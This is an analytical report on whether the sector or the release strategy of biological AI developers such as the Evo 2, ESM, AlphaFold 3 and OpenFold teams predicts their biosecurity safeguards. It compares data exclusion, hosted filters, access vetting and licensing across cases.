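In August 2026 *Science* published the study in which scientists used Evo models to write whole bacteriophage genomes. The same core group did the work, but without its corporate partner, NVIDIA. Of the eight authors Stanford University named, seven are at Stanford and one, Max Wilkinson, is at the Broad Institute and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. Six of the eight, including Hie and the first author, Samuel King, also appear on the Evo 2 paper. The funders included Arc, the US National Science Foundation and a Stanford institute.

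By authors' employers, this study is much more academic than the model it relied on, which is a good reason to classify each release separately. News coverage would not have settled the matter:

- Zimmer credited scientists at the Arc Institute.
- Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature* credited Stanford and Arc.
- CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards* credited Stanford and the Broad Institute.
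- Stanford's own article credited "a team of Stanford scientists", while Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* is a first-person account of the same work.

The main precaution was already built into Evo 2, whose training data excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes. The team also chose a safe starting point by training the model further on ΦX174, a bacteriophage that infects only *E. coli*, and about 15,000 of its closest relatives. Biologists have studied ΦX174 for nearly a century, so the team had good grounds to expect similar viruses to be harmless to people. Arc reported that the new phages had no effect on unrelated bacterial strains.

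Zimmer wrote that Evo cannot generate viruses that could threaten humans, which may be true of the model as released. But in a commentary in *Science*, Hanke and Thomas Inglesby, also of Johns Hopkins, warned that further training on pathogen data could partly undo the exclusion. Scientific American reported that they consider it an open question how easy this would be and how much ability it would restore. King's team had used further training to steer Evo towards one family of viruses, but that is easier than training it on viruses absent from its original data, because Evo 2 had already been trained on many bacteriophages.

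No rule required any of these precautions. The week before, the US National Institutes of Health had introduced a policy that bars experiments making biological agents more harmful. The agency told Zimmer that the policy does not prohibit computer-based work unless it involves an "entity of concern". Hanke pointed out that there is no agreed way to judge the danger of a virus designed with an AI model.

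### A university laboratory with spinouts

The Institute for Protein Design looks like a simpler case because it is part of the University of Washington. In December 2025 it released RFdiffusion3 as open-source software and announced the release as its own. Teran noted that the model is about ten times faster than its predecessor and does jobs that used to need several specialised models. American universities normally own what their employees invent, so the university probably held the original rights to RFdiffusion3.

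The institute is harder to classify because its researchers start and join companies. It has produced many, including Xaira Therapeutics, a drug company that started in 2024 with more than $1 billion in funding. David Baker co-founded Xaira, and several of the researchers who had developed RFdiffusion went to work there.

If Xaira builds a private model with the same methods, all five facts will indicate a company. An analyst using sector labels would then have one open academic model and one closed corporate model, and might treat them as independent evidence about how the sectors behave, even though they would share a founder, some staff and much of their science. That overlap would also make the pair informative. If researchers who published their weights at a university stop doing so at a company, then the employer makes a difference, and the sector label correctly predicts the change.

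A university professor may also own part of a spinout that benefits from a model. This ownership does not appear in the paper's list of affiliations, but it is usually in the statement of competing interests.

### A shared project of companies and universities

The OpenFold Consortium builds open models that predict protein structures, as AlphaFold does. Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University leads much of the science, and the consortium's members include drug and biotechnology companies. A nonprofit, the Open Molecular Software Foundation, hosts the project. OpenFold would therefore be classified as a nonprofit by legal form, but its contributors work in both academia and industry. The analyst should check who supplied the computing power for each model, because it could be a different member or cloud company each time.

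OpenFold is more open than the typical academic model, despite its corporate members. The consortium has released preview versions of its newest model along with all of its training data, which Teran described as unusual as drug companies increasingly train models on private data. By Epoch AI's count, only 46% of recent biology models share their training data and 23% have open weights, and universities built most of the models it counted.

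Companies have a reason to join a consortium because they can share the cost of a basic tool and still compete with their own data and drug candidates. A company can therefore support an open model through the consortium while keeping another model private, so the label "corporate" would poorly predict access to one of the two.

The members of a consortium also have to agree on a common release policy, so persuading one laboratory head or one company's lawyers may achieve little. Anyone who wants OpenFold to adopt a safeguard would need to approach the people who govern the project, preferably before a training run begins.

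### Where the label still works

Many releases are easy to classify. If a single university group trains a small model on the university's computers, all the authors work there, and the group leader decides what to publish, then all five facts indicate an academic developer, and the incentives Turner described should apply in full. Most biological AI models are small enough for a university group to train without a corporate partner. Epoch AI found that the majority have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, compared with 40 billion for the largest version of Evo 2.

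The label "corporate" also works for a company with a wholly private model, such as those that Isomorphic Labs and Nabla keep for their own use. The company employs the developers, owns the rights and decides who gets access. Ordinary rental of computers from a cloud provider need not change the classification, because the provider has no stake in the model. The label correctly predicts that outsiders will not get the weights, but it does not predict whether the company has adopted safeguards.

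### Whether mixed cases are too few to matter

One could still defend the sector label by arguing that Evo 2 and OpenFold are famous exceptions in a field made up mostly of ordinary university groups.

The numbers partly support a two-sector scheme, since university models dominate Epoch AI's database. But research institutes came second, and the scheme has no obvious place for independent ones. Epoch AI has not published a count of models that companies and universities built together, but it found that 29% of the models with known developers involved organisations in more than one country. Joint work is evidently common, although many of these models may come from partnerships between two universities. Someone could roughly count the mixed cases in the public database in a few days.

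Few models from ordinary university groups are likely to come close to Evo 2's reach. Arc reported that by March 2026, users had downloaded Evo 2 more than 88,000 times from GitHub and more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face, and that its two main versions had together received over eight million API requests. These figures overstate the number of people involved, because one user can download a model repeatedly and a program can send thousands of requests. Programmers had also made 380 copies of the code on GitHub, a more conservative sign of serious interest because they usually copy code there before modifying it.

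Like Evo 2, other leading tools come from developers that fit neither sector neatly. Teran cited Boltz-2, OpenFold and RFdiffusion3 as evidence that open-source biological AI was still thriving. MIT and the drug company Recursion released Boltz-2 together, OpenFold is a consortium, and RFdiffusion3 comes from a university laboratory with many spinouts. Later developers also build on a few popular models. About one in five models in Epoch AI's database is adapted from an earlier one, and 58 of those 253 adaptations started from versions of ESM-2, a protein model from a team at Meta. A decision about the original model's data or access can therefore carry over into dozens of later models.

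How mixed cases are classified matters most when comparing safeguards, because the few models that have safeguards include mixed cases. In the earlier illustration, two of 128 corporate biological AI models and 15 of the 1,046 other models had safeguards, which are nearly equal rates. If Evo 2 is one of those 15 and an analyst counts it as corporate because NVIDIA supplied the computers, the corporate rate becomes three of 129, or 2.3%, against 1.3% for everyone else. Reclassifying that one model makes the corporate rate about 1.7 times the rate for other developers.

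For the many obscure models, the ordinary label is easy to assign and usually accurate enough. Collecting the five facts is worth the effort for the 72 models that Epoch AI calls notable and for any other model with a safeguard.

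## The ESM models: one team in a corporation, a start-up and a nonprofit

Even when analysts classify every developer correctly, the companies and other developers they compare employ different people who build different models. A careful team might be careful wherever it worked. Analysts can address this by following a single team from one employer to the next, as economists do with workers who change jobs. The team probably accounts for whatever stays the same after a move, while the employer may account for what changes.

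The core members of the team behind the ESM (Evolutionary Scale Modeling) models began at Meta, the owner of Facebook, and later worked at the start-up EvolutionaryScale. In November 2025 they joined Biohub, the nonprofit created by Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the physician Priscilla Chan.

The team trains its language models to guess amino acids, much as DNA models are trained to guess DNA letters. Meta's ESM-2 and its successor ESMC turn a protein's sequence into numbers that reflect its structure and function, and scientists can feed these numbers into other programs. ESM3 can also generate new proteins to a user's specification. ESMFold2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape, and the team has run it in reverse to design proteins that bind to a chosen target.

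### How much of the team moved

Alex Rives started and led the ESM project at Meta, was a founder and chief scientist of EvolutionaryScale, and is now head of science at Biohub, according to Biohub's *Alex Rives*. Salvatore Candido, a vice president at Biohub, is an author of the ESM3 paper and the first author of the 2026 preprint. In an interview for Benchling's *Behind the Model*, Candido described the ESM team as one group that had released a series of models.

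Fifteen of ESM3's 25 authors are also among the 2026 preprint's 41, which gives a rough measure of the overlap. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology*, the software page for the 2026 release, includes both author lists.

That 60% understates the continuity, because some of the 25 were outside collaborators, such as Patrick Hsu of the Arc Institute. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, the 2024 preprint by Hayes, Rao and colleagues, lists 20 authors with Rives's affiliation, EvolutionaryScale. Fifteen of those 20 worked on the 2026 preprint, including all seven joint first authors.

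The overlap with Meta is harder to measure. Hugging Face's *ESM* lists 11 authors for the project's first paper, published in 2019. Three of them, Rives, Tom Sercu and Zeming Lin, also co-wrote both later papers. ESM-2 came out three years after the first paper, so the overlap with the team that built it is probably larger.

The 2026 preprint has 41 authors, 26 of whom had not worked on the ESM3 paper. Some probably came from Biohub's laboratories, since the preprint includes laboratory tests of designed proteins. One newcomer is Jassi Pannu, the biosecurity researcher who also co-wrote the Evo 2 paper.

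The leaders and most of the main model builders therefore stayed together through the second move, while the first move is less certain.

### Two companies with different practices

| Developer and model | What outsiders could get | Published risk work | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: ESM-2 (2022) | Code and weights | None known | None known |
| EvolutionaryScale: ESM3 (June 2024) | Weights of the smallest version, for non-commercial use; hosted access to larger ones | A promise to evaluate risk before release; a paper describing mitigations | Open version trained without virus data and some proteins from other dangerous organisms; keyword filter |
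| EvolutionaryScale: first ESMC models (December 2024) | Weights of the two smaller versions; hosted access to the largest | The same general promise | None known, apart from having to apply for access to the company's hosted service |
| Biohub: ESMC, ESMFold2 and ESM Atlas (May 2026) | Code and weights for commercial or academic use; open Atlas data; free hosted access | Safety team, risk assessment of every component, evaluations | Filters on the hosted platform |

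Meta released the code and trained weights for ESM-2, according to its *Evolutionary Scale Modeling*. *GeoEPred*, a study that used ESM-2, reports that it was trained on about 65 million protein sequences from UniRef, a large public database. Meta does not appear to have published a risk assessment or a safeguard for the model.

EvolutionaryScale raised a $142 million seed round. It was a public benefit company, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In its Responsible Development Framework, it promised to communicate the benefits and risks of its research, evaluate models rigorously before public deployment, adopt precautions, and keep governments and civil society informed.

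As a safeguard, EvolutionaryScale removed data related to viruses for ESM3-open, the small version whose weights it published. It also removed some proteins from organisms on the US Department of Agriculture's list of select agents and toxins, which the government controls because they are dangerous. The company filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does.

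The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, the introduction to a podcast interview with Pannu, reports that leaving out such data sharply reduced the ESM models' performance on dangerous tasks but preserved their useful abilities. This is a secondhand summary, but it fits the UK AI Security Institute's finding about filtering.

Other restrictions on ESM3 had a commercial purpose. Nagel (2024) reported that at launch the main model was in a closed beta and only the small version had downloadable weights. EvolutionaryScale barred companies from using that version and barred everyone from using it to train similar models. Those terms protected the start-up from competitors, but a ban on commercial use would hardly have deterred someone who wanted to misuse the model.

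Meta and EvolutionaryScale were both companies, so corporate status cannot explain why EvolutionaryScale published a safeguard and Meta apparently did not. It also cannot explain the differences within EvolutionaryScale. Six months after releasing ESM3, the start-up launched ESMC in three sizes. The *Model Card for esmc-600m-2024-12*, which covers the middle size, includes a licence notice but no safety statement. After the company added ESMC to its software page, the page still mentioned specific precautions only for ESM3-open.

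EvolutionaryScale may have assessed ESMC without publishing the result. It may also have considered ESMC less worrying because it is mainly designed to represent proteins rather than generate them. If so, the type of model affected EvolutionaryScale's precautions more than its status as a company did.

### How Biohub released a model that the company had kept hosted

Axios' *Zuckerberg and Chan bet AI can cure all disease* reported that the couple's philanthropy had bought EvolutionaryScale for an undisclosed price and that the company's 50 employees would join Biohub. Biohub is a 501(c)(3), a tax-exempt charity under US law.

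On 27 May 2026, Biohub (2026) released ESMC, ESMFold2 and ESM Atlas, a map of 6.8 billion protein sequences and 1.1 billion predicted structures. The ESMC release included the weights of the largest version, which has six billion parameters.

EvolutionaryScale had not let anyone download those weights. Its *Cambrian Open License Agreement* covered the smallest model's weights but only the code for the largest. To use the largest, people had to apply for access to Forge, the company's service, or pay to run it through Amazon's cloud.

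Biohub appears to have opened the existing ESMC model rather than a new one with the same name. Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, wrote that ESMFold2 is based on a protein language model that Rives's team unveiled in 2024. That description fits ESMC, which Biohub used to build ESMFold2. Phylo (2026), a company that added ESMC to its own product, described the largest version as "fully open for the first time".

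The new licence is also looser. Biohub uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the models. EvolutionaryScale's licence for the smallest ESMC model required users to follow an acceptable use policy and let the company end the licence if they broke that policy. Biohub also asks users to follow its own policy, but the MIT licence doesn't require them to, so Biohub would probably struggle to enforce the policy against someone who had only downloaded the weights. EvolutionaryScale now lists ESM3-open under the MIT licence too, while offering the larger ESM3 models through its API.

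Anyone repeating this comparison should look for records from the time of each release. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM Cambrian*, the post that introduced ESMC, now contains Biohub's safety statement, the new licence and a reference to a preprint from June 2026. Someone who mistook it for a 2024 document would credit the start-up with the nonprofit's safety team and decision to open the weights.

### The risk work and safeguards at Biohub

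Biohub has a safety team that assesses models before release and develops precautions where it thinks they are needed. For the May release, the team assessed each component, including the system for designing binding proteins. It considered accidents and deliberate misuse, and looked at comparable open models already available. The comparison matters because releasing a model adds less risk if people can already download something similar.

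Biohub also tested whether its models would improve someone's ability to do specific tasks relevant to misuse. *ESMC*, the model card for the language model, does not list the tasks or results, so readers cannot tell from the card how demanding the evaluation was. It refers them to the preprint's appendix for the full details. Biohub's *ESMFold2* also reports a risk assessment before release. In both cases, Biohub says these assessments informed its decision to publish the code and weights.

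The main safeguard is a set of filters on Biohub's free hosted platform that detect and restrict keywords and sequences corresponding to controlled pathogens and toxins. Researchers with a legitimate need can request fuller access, though a review may take up to 30 days, according to Biohub's *Request for Research Access*. Biohub's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) prohibits weapons research, reconstructing sequences of concern and bypassing the filters. Biohub reserves the right to monitor use and suspend people who break the rules.

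As with Evo 2, anyone the platform turns away can download the weights instead. ESMFold2's Hugging Face page showed about 274,000 downloads in a month. Like Evo 2's figure, this overstates the number of people, but the model is clearly used a lot outside the platform.

Biohub does not report leaving dangerous sequences out of the training data. ESMC's model card lists UniRef, MGnify and the Joint Genome Institute's collection as sources, and the last two add many sequences from environmental samples. The card describes how the team grouped similar sequences but mentions no exclusion of viruses or toxins. ESMFold2's card names two databases of protein structures and also mentions no exclusion.

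If ESMC is the 2024 model, EvolutionaryScale chose its training data, and Biohub could not have removed sequences from that data without retraining the model. When it took over the trained model, Biohub could still decide whether to publish the weights, what to filter on its platform and whether to do more safety work before release. An analyst should therefore attribute ESMC's data to the company and the 2026 release to the nonprofit. Responsibility for ESMFold2 is harder to divide, because Biohub's acknowledgements for that model thank both its own research team and the earlier EvolutionaryScale team.

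By Epoch AI's rules, ESM3-open and the 2026 release would probably both count as having a safeguard. But ESM3-open's safeguard comes with the download, while a user who downloads ESMC avoids the only technical safeguard that Biohub describes. Releasing ESMC this way may be reasonable if the risk assessment found little danger, but it would be wrong to conclude that the team kept the same safeguards when it moved.

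### What the case says about sector

The case contradicts two strict versions of the sector theory, that only companies do risk work and that all companies do it. Biohub, a nonprofit, assessed its models and tested them for misuse before release, so the first is false. Meta published no such work for ESM-2, so the second is also false unless Meta did the work without publishing it. One team can disprove a rule that allows no exceptions, but it is weak evidence of which sector is more careful on average.

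Sector is better at predicting openness. The start-up, EvolutionaryScale, kept its largest ESMC model on hosted services, including one that charged fees, while the nonprofit gave the weights away. This fits the expectation that companies are more closed. But EvolutionaryScale had an obvious commercial reason to keep the weights, and there is no evidence that it did so to prevent misuse.

The ESM team never worked as an ordinary university group, so this case can't test the academic side of the usual comparison between academic and corporate developers. The team's closest link to academia is Rives, an assistant professor at MIT and a core member of the Broad Institute, a research institute in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Biohub announced that he would keep both affiliations, so the incentives that Turner described may affect him personally. But Biohub is unlike most university laboratories.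 It has a safety team and plans to expand its computing to 10,000 GPUs (the chips used to train AI) by 2028, according to its *Launching the first large-scale scientific initiative combining frontier AI with frontier biology*.

### Rival explanations

Most of the main ESM3 scientists worked at both the start-up and the nonprofit, so it is less likely that both organizations did risk work because each happened to recruit a careful team. But newcomers could have introduced or strengthened the practice at Biohub, and Biohub's descriptions of the release do not name the safety team's members.

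Pannu's role is a reason to take this possibility seriously. Evo 2 and the ESM models are among the best-known biological AI models with documented precautions, but they are not fully independent evidence about nonprofits and companies because they share team members. Pannu worked on Evo 2 and the 2026 release, and Patrick Hsu worked on Evo 2 and ESM3. Having a biosecurity researcher on the team might predict risk work better than the type of employer does, but two projects are far too few to test that.

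The team may have brought its habit of assessing risk from EvolutionaryScale, and Biohub released the models only about six months after announcing that the team would join. Another nonprofit whose scientists had never done a risk assessment might not do one. The case shows that a team can keep assessing risk after it changes sector, but not that Biohub would have done so without this team.

Public concern also grew over the period, so a team at any kind of organisation might have done more about risk in 2026 than in 2022. ESM-2 came out before the 2024 commitments on responsible protein design, and ESM3 after them. In February 2026, Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* covered a report warning that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments. Like Hanke, Pannu complained that developers had no expert guidance on which data to leave out.

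However, rising concern cannot be the whole explanation. Safeguards were still very rare in Epoch AI's 2026 survey, so most developers did not respond to the concern in a way the survey could detect. Concern may have affected prominent teams more, whose releases attract news coverage and whose models are more capable.

The models' abilities could plausibly explain the change between Meta and EvolutionaryScale. ESM3 could generate proteins from combined instructions about sequence, structure and function, and Villalobos and Atanasov found that the most capable models tend to have more safeguards. At Biohub, the models became even more useful for design. In laboratory tests against five targets related to cancer and immunity, 36% to 88% of the small binding proteins designed with ESMFold2 worked, depending on the target. A team at any kind of organization might reasonably add a safety review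 for a system like that.

Ability is a much weaker explanation for the opening of ESMC's largest version. If the 2024 and 2026 models are the same, the release changed without any change in the model's abilities. This comparison is the most informative in the case because the model and most of the core team stayed the same.

The model's abilities relative to its competitors may have changed, though. Sergey Ovchinnikov, a computational biologist at MIT, told Callaway and Naddaf that other open models, which Biohub had not compared directly with ESMFold2, had also predicted protein interactions impressively well. Since Biohub's risk assessments consider comparable open models, the team could have judged the same weights safer to release in 2026 than in 2024 without becoming less cautious.

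The team's funding and business model changed at the same time as its legal form. EvolutionaryScale had investors and sold access to its models, while Biohub has philanthropic backing and gives its models away. Either difference could explain why Biohub opened the weights, and we can't separate their effects from that of nonprofit status in this case. Generous funding could also explain how Biohub could afford a safety team.

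The evidence counts modestly against sector as a predictor of risk work, because the practice differed between two companies and continued when the team moved to a nonprofit. It does not rule out an effect of the employer, since time, funding and the available alternatives changed at the same time.

A better test would compare the ESM team with one that stayed at the same kind of institution over the same years. The Institute for Protein Design is a good candidate because it remained at the University of Washington while it released several versions of RFdiffusion. If its risk work grew as much as the ESM team's, changing employers probably had little to do with the ESM team's growth in risk work. The RFdiffusion developers who left for Xaira would add an example of a move from a university to a company, which the ESM case lacks, but only if Xaira disclosed how it handles risk.

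## Testing release strategy as a predictor

Release strategy has a clearer causal link to safeguards than sector does. A university or company that keeps a model on its own computers can take precautions that are impossible for one that releases the weights. If release strategy matters more than sector, a professor who hosts a model should have safeguards more like those of a company that hosts one than those of a professor who releases the weights.

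### How the release decision limits the choice of safeguards

With hosted access, every request passes through the developer's computers, so the developer can ask who the user is, compare the submitted sequence with a list of dangerous ones, and inspect the output before sending it. If the developer discovers a gap in its filter, it can fix the gap for all users at once.

A developer of an open-weight model has to rely mostly on steps it took before release: choosing the training data, altering the trained model, and perhaps holding back the most capable version.

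Some developers take a middle course and send the weights only to people who apply. They can check each applicant once, but after that they have to trust the recipient.

| Safeguard | Hosted access | Weights on request | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out dangerous data | Possible | Possible, but a recipient can retrain the model | Possible, but anyone can retrain the model |
| Checking users | At sign-up and at any time afterwards | Once, before the download | Not possible |
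| Filtering requests and outputs | Possible | Recipient can remove the filter | Anyone can remove the filter |
| Keeping logs | Every request | Who received a copy | Number of downloads at most |
| Withdrawing access | Immediate | Can end the permission but not retrieve the copy | Not possible in practice |

Researchers have restored hidden abilities by retraining models on public data, according to Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026).

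Hosting also has weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body for frontier LLM developers, warns that AI agents may be able to use published papers and open software to reproduce part of what a restricted tool does. The brief suggests extra authorisation, logging and human review for the riskiest work. Vetting can also fail. According to Teran, reports of unauthorised access appeared within days when Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected cybersecurity partners.

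### When the prediction is true by definition

Epoch AI counts access restrictions as a safeguard, which is reasonable because they can keep a model away from people who would misuse it. But under this definition, every restricted release has a safeguard, so the prediction that restricted releases will have safeguards is true by definition.

Suppose that, out of 100 models, developers restrict access to ten by checking who the users are, and also filter requests for two of those ten. The other 90 have open weights, and developers left dangerous data out of the training set for two of them. If checking users counts as a safeguard, ten out of ten restricted models have one, compared with two out of 90 open models. If it doesn't count, only two of the ten restricted models have a safeguard, so most of the gap comes from counting the access restriction itself.

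The remedy is to record access separately and count only the developer's other safeguards. By this count, two of the ten restricted models (20%) have safeguards, compared with 2% of the open models. The remaining gap is evidence that release strategy predicts other safeguards, because the comparison could have come out the other way.

Some circularity remains even then, because a filter is effective only if the developer hosts the model. A stricter test would use only measures that every developer could take: leaving out data, altering the model after training, testing it for dangerous abilities and assessing the risk before release. If developers who host their models also take these measures more often, release strategy indicates something about how careful they are, but if they only filter more often, it indicates which tools they had available.

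Nobody has published such a test, but Epoch AI's survey figures allow a rough check on the idea that hosting leads to safeguards. About 45 of the 1,196 models surveyed (3.8%) are available only through an API. At most 22 of these can be frontier LLMs, so at least 23 are biological AI models or research agents. Only 17 models in those two groups have any documented safeguard, so at least six of the API-only models have none, although their developers were well placed to add one.

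Only one of the 17 has a documented filter on its inputs or outputs, so at least 22 of the 23 API-only models have no documented filter. Even if the survey missed a few, the rate is low for the one safeguard that hosting makes much easier.

The pattern is very different among frontier LLMs. Based on Epoch AI's percentages, 20 of the 21 with safeguards use filters and 13 restrict access. Most of these models are hosted too, so hosting cannot explain the difference. Hosting makes a filter possible, but the developer still needs a reason to build one. Frontier LLM developers have policies that call for filters, serve a very large public, and have the staff to do the work.

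Release strategy better predicts which safeguard a developer will choose, if it chooses any. Evo 2 came from a nonprofit and ESM3-open from a start-up, so their sectors would not have predicted that they would share a safeguard. But both models had open weights, and both teams left dangerous data out of training.

### Restricting a model for safety or for money

Recording access separately does not show an outsider why a company restricts it. The company may keep its model weights private because they are dangerous or because they are valuable. The motive matters for prediction because a commercial restriction is likely to end when it is no longer profitable.

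The most direct evidence is the reason the developer gave at the time. Reasons the developer offered later, after criticism, deserve less weight, as do reasons someone else offered on the developer's behalf.

An analyst can also look at whom a developer excludes and what it holds back. Terms that exclude companies but admit any academic protect revenue rather than safety, since a dangerous person may well have a university post. Terms that admit both but require applicants to state their intended use are more likely to be about safety. A developer that blocks toxins and viruses is probably worried about misuse, while one that blocks the functions a competitor would pay for is probably worried about competitors.

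Google DeepMind has cited safety at least once as a reason for withholding parts of a model. In September 2023 it released the code for AlphaMissense, which helps scientists understand rare genetic diseases, but withheld parts of the model to prevent unsafe uses. According to *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source* (Johnson, 2024), the company's responsible AI team and an outside biosafety expert had assessed that decision. Johnson, then a doctoral student in computer science, argued from this case that DeepMind would have cited biosecurity for AlphaFold 3 if that had been its motive. DeepMind's silence is not conclusive, because companies do not always announce their motives, but there is stronger evidence about AlphaFold 3.

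### AlphaFold 3, from server to download

Google DeepMind and its drug-discovery sister company, Isomorphic Labs, published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. The model predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including many drugs. The companies did not release its code or weights, but they opened a free server for noncommercial research, limited to ten predictions a day and later to 20. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* reported that users had to pick small molecules from a fixed list.

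DeepMind had assessed the risk before this release. *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024), published on launch day, describes the process. The company's responsibility team and the AlphaFold team analysed possible harms and benefits with outside experts, and an internal safety council reviewed their work. Over the life of the AlphaFold project, DeepMind had consulted more than 50 experts in fields such as virology, DNA synthesis and national security.

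The assessors compared AlphaFold 3 with resources that were already available. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, holds experimentally determined structures of many viral proteins, and other prediction tools were freely available. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of molecules but does not design new ones. DeepMind concluded that the model did not materially increase risk compared with those other tools and could be released safely.

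DeepMind nevertheless blocked a small number of viral protein sequences on the server. Griffin and colleagues presented this as a screening experiment to prepare for more powerful models, and asked for feedback. The block is a real but narrow safeguard, and it depended on DeepMind hosting the model.

The limits on access had a different, commercial purpose. Pushmeet Kohli, who led DeepMind's science research, told *Nature* that the company had to balance scientific access against "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery", as Johnson quotes him. The terms fit that explanation, since the server shut out commercial users and would not accept new drug-like molecules, which a rival drug company would most want to test.

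DeepMind's own assessment suggested that it had not kept AlphaFold 3 closed for safety. The confusion about its motive came from *Nature*. Magdalena Skipper, the journal's editor in chief, said in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) that the journal considers biosecurity, among other factors, when it decides whether authors must share code. She was describing general policy, but a reader could easily take biosecurity to be DeepMind's reason for keeping the model closed.

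Scientists objected quickly. Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, had repeatedly asked for the code and never received it. He and his colleagues submitted a protest letter on 14 May, and more than 1,000 people had signed it by the end of the month. The paper did include pseudocode, an outline of the algorithms, but Dunbrack and his colleagues expected that turning it into working software would take months.

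Kohli and Max Jaderberg of Isomorphic Labs then promised to release the model for academic use within six months. The companies released the code and weights on 11 November 2024, according to an update to Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules* (2024).

AlphaFold 3's weights are still not open in the strict sense, because not everyone can get them. Applicants must give their name, country and noncommercial organisation on Google DeepMind's request form, *AlphaFold 3*, and the company grants access at its sole discretion. Recipients may not share the weights with outsiders, use them for commercial work, or train a similar model on AlphaFold 3's output. Each copy carries a unique identifier, and Google may keep records of who downloaded it. Those records could help trace a leaked copy, whether it ended up with a competitor or a terrorist. But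 the key terms listed on the form cover only commerce, copying and publication, and do not include biological misuse.

By June 2026, Google DeepMind had loosened the terms for the code, which its *AlphaFold 3* repository offered under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows commercial use. The request form still lists a noncommercial licence for the code. DeepMind had not loosened the terms for the weights, which remained available only on request.

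The November release changed which safeguards could work. A scientist with the weights can run AlphaFold 3 on a university's own computers, where DeepMind can't see how it is used and the server's block on viral sequences doesn't apply. DeepMind does know who received each copy. If DeepMind's assessment was right that the model was not very dangerous, the change added little risk. But DeepMind announced no new assessment with the release, and its May document had described access through the server.

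Sector cannot explain why the developers' control over the model's use fell sharply in November 2024. They were companies before and after, and the model was the same.

Sector may have affected the original release, though. Mohammed AlQuraishi, the Columbia scientist behind OpenFold, complained to GEN that *Nature* expects academics to provide their code but excuses industrial laboratories. If he is right, the journal makes academics more open than companies, and the release decision then limits everyone's safeguards. Sector would therefore affect safeguards partly through release strategy, so the two would not be entirely separate predictors.

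DeepMind took a similar path with AlphaGenome, a DNA model that helps predict the effects of genetic variants. It offered the model through an API in June 2025, then published the work in *Nature* and gave access to the model itself in January 2026 (Avsec and Latysheva, 2025, *AlphaGenome*). In its *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use*, Google again reserves the right to decide which organisations receive the weights. These are only two cases, but they suggest that DeepMind's releases follow a publication schedule at least as much as a judgement about each model's risk.

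### Restricted access for trusted partners

Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs described their wider approach in *Our approach to bioresilience*, published on 16 July 2026. They said they had advanced more than 15 partnerships in the previous year to prevent misuse, detect outbreaks and respond to them. They also promised trusted researchers access to DeepMind's latest systems for designing vaccines and other countermeasures.

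The statement sets out a four-step safety process of threat modelling, evaluations, mitigations and monitoring, and gives Gemini, a frontier LLM, as its example. According to AI News' *Examining Google DeepMind AI bioresilience push* (2026), DeepMind trains Gemini to refuse harmful requests, uses classifiers to flag risky activity in real time, and searches its logs for misuse that the classifiers miss. Most of these measures require DeepMind to host the model, and none would protect a copy of AlphaFold 3 on somebody else's computer.

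The companies are also trying to adapt SynthID, DeepMind's watermark for AI-generated images and text, to biological sequences so that DNA manufacturers could recognise those that came from an AI model. This might eventually protect against misuse outside the developer's service, but the work is still exploratory, and someone with the model's weights may be able to switch the watermark off.

In the July statement, Isomorphic Labs offered to have a dedicated unit use its private drug-design system for governments and nonprofits during an outbreak. The offer is generous, and it leaves the company in full control of a valuable product.

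DeepMind classes access for selected partners as a "low-risk" restricted release rather than a public deployment, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). This may be sensible, since a few vetted scientists are less likely to cause harm than the whole public. Restricting access can reduce the need for other precautions, so restricted releases might have fewer additional safeguards than the simple theory predicts. A count of safeguards that left out access restrictions would make a careful developer look careless.

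OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind is a clearer case of restriction for safety. Teran reported that OpenAI launched it on 16 April 2026 as a preview for approved users, including the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. It is a language model specialised for the life sciences and belongs with the frontier LLMs, not with biological AI models such as AlphaFold. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls it a "frontier reasoning model".

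In May 2026 OpenAI extended access to selected US government and allied partners with approved public health or biodefence missions, and invited other developers of defensive tools to apply. Academics, nonprofits and companies from any country can qualify if their project has a clear public benefit, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. Successful applicants can use the model through the API for free, according to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*.

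OpenAI's terms are almost the reverse of AlphaFold 3's. Amgen could not have obtained the AlphaFold 3 weights for its own research, because DeepMind excludes commercial work. OpenAI admitted Amgen at the start and asks applicants to the biodefence programme what they plan to build. OpenAI had also judged the risk beforehand, when it rated another of its products, ChatGPT agent, as highly capable in biology under its internal safety policy in July 2025 and switched on stronger safeguards.

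Commercial motives also explain part of this release strategy. OpenAI normally hosts its leading models because it sells access to them, so hosting alone is not evidence of caution. Giving large drug companies early access is also a good way to win customers. Safety explains the vetting better than it explains the hosting or the early access.

### Whether caution comes before the release decision

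In the table's mechanism, a developer's release decision leads to its choice of safeguards. But a developer could instead judge a model dangerous and therefore decide both to host it and to filter requests. Release strategy would still predict safeguards, but only because both resulted from the developer's caution.

For predicting which developers have safeguards, it doesn't matter whether hosting leads to safeguards or caution leads to both. It matters a great deal to a funder considering paying for hosting. The money will produce safeguards if hosting leads to them, but if caution leads to both, the funder may get a hosted model with no filter, run by a team that never saw the need for one.

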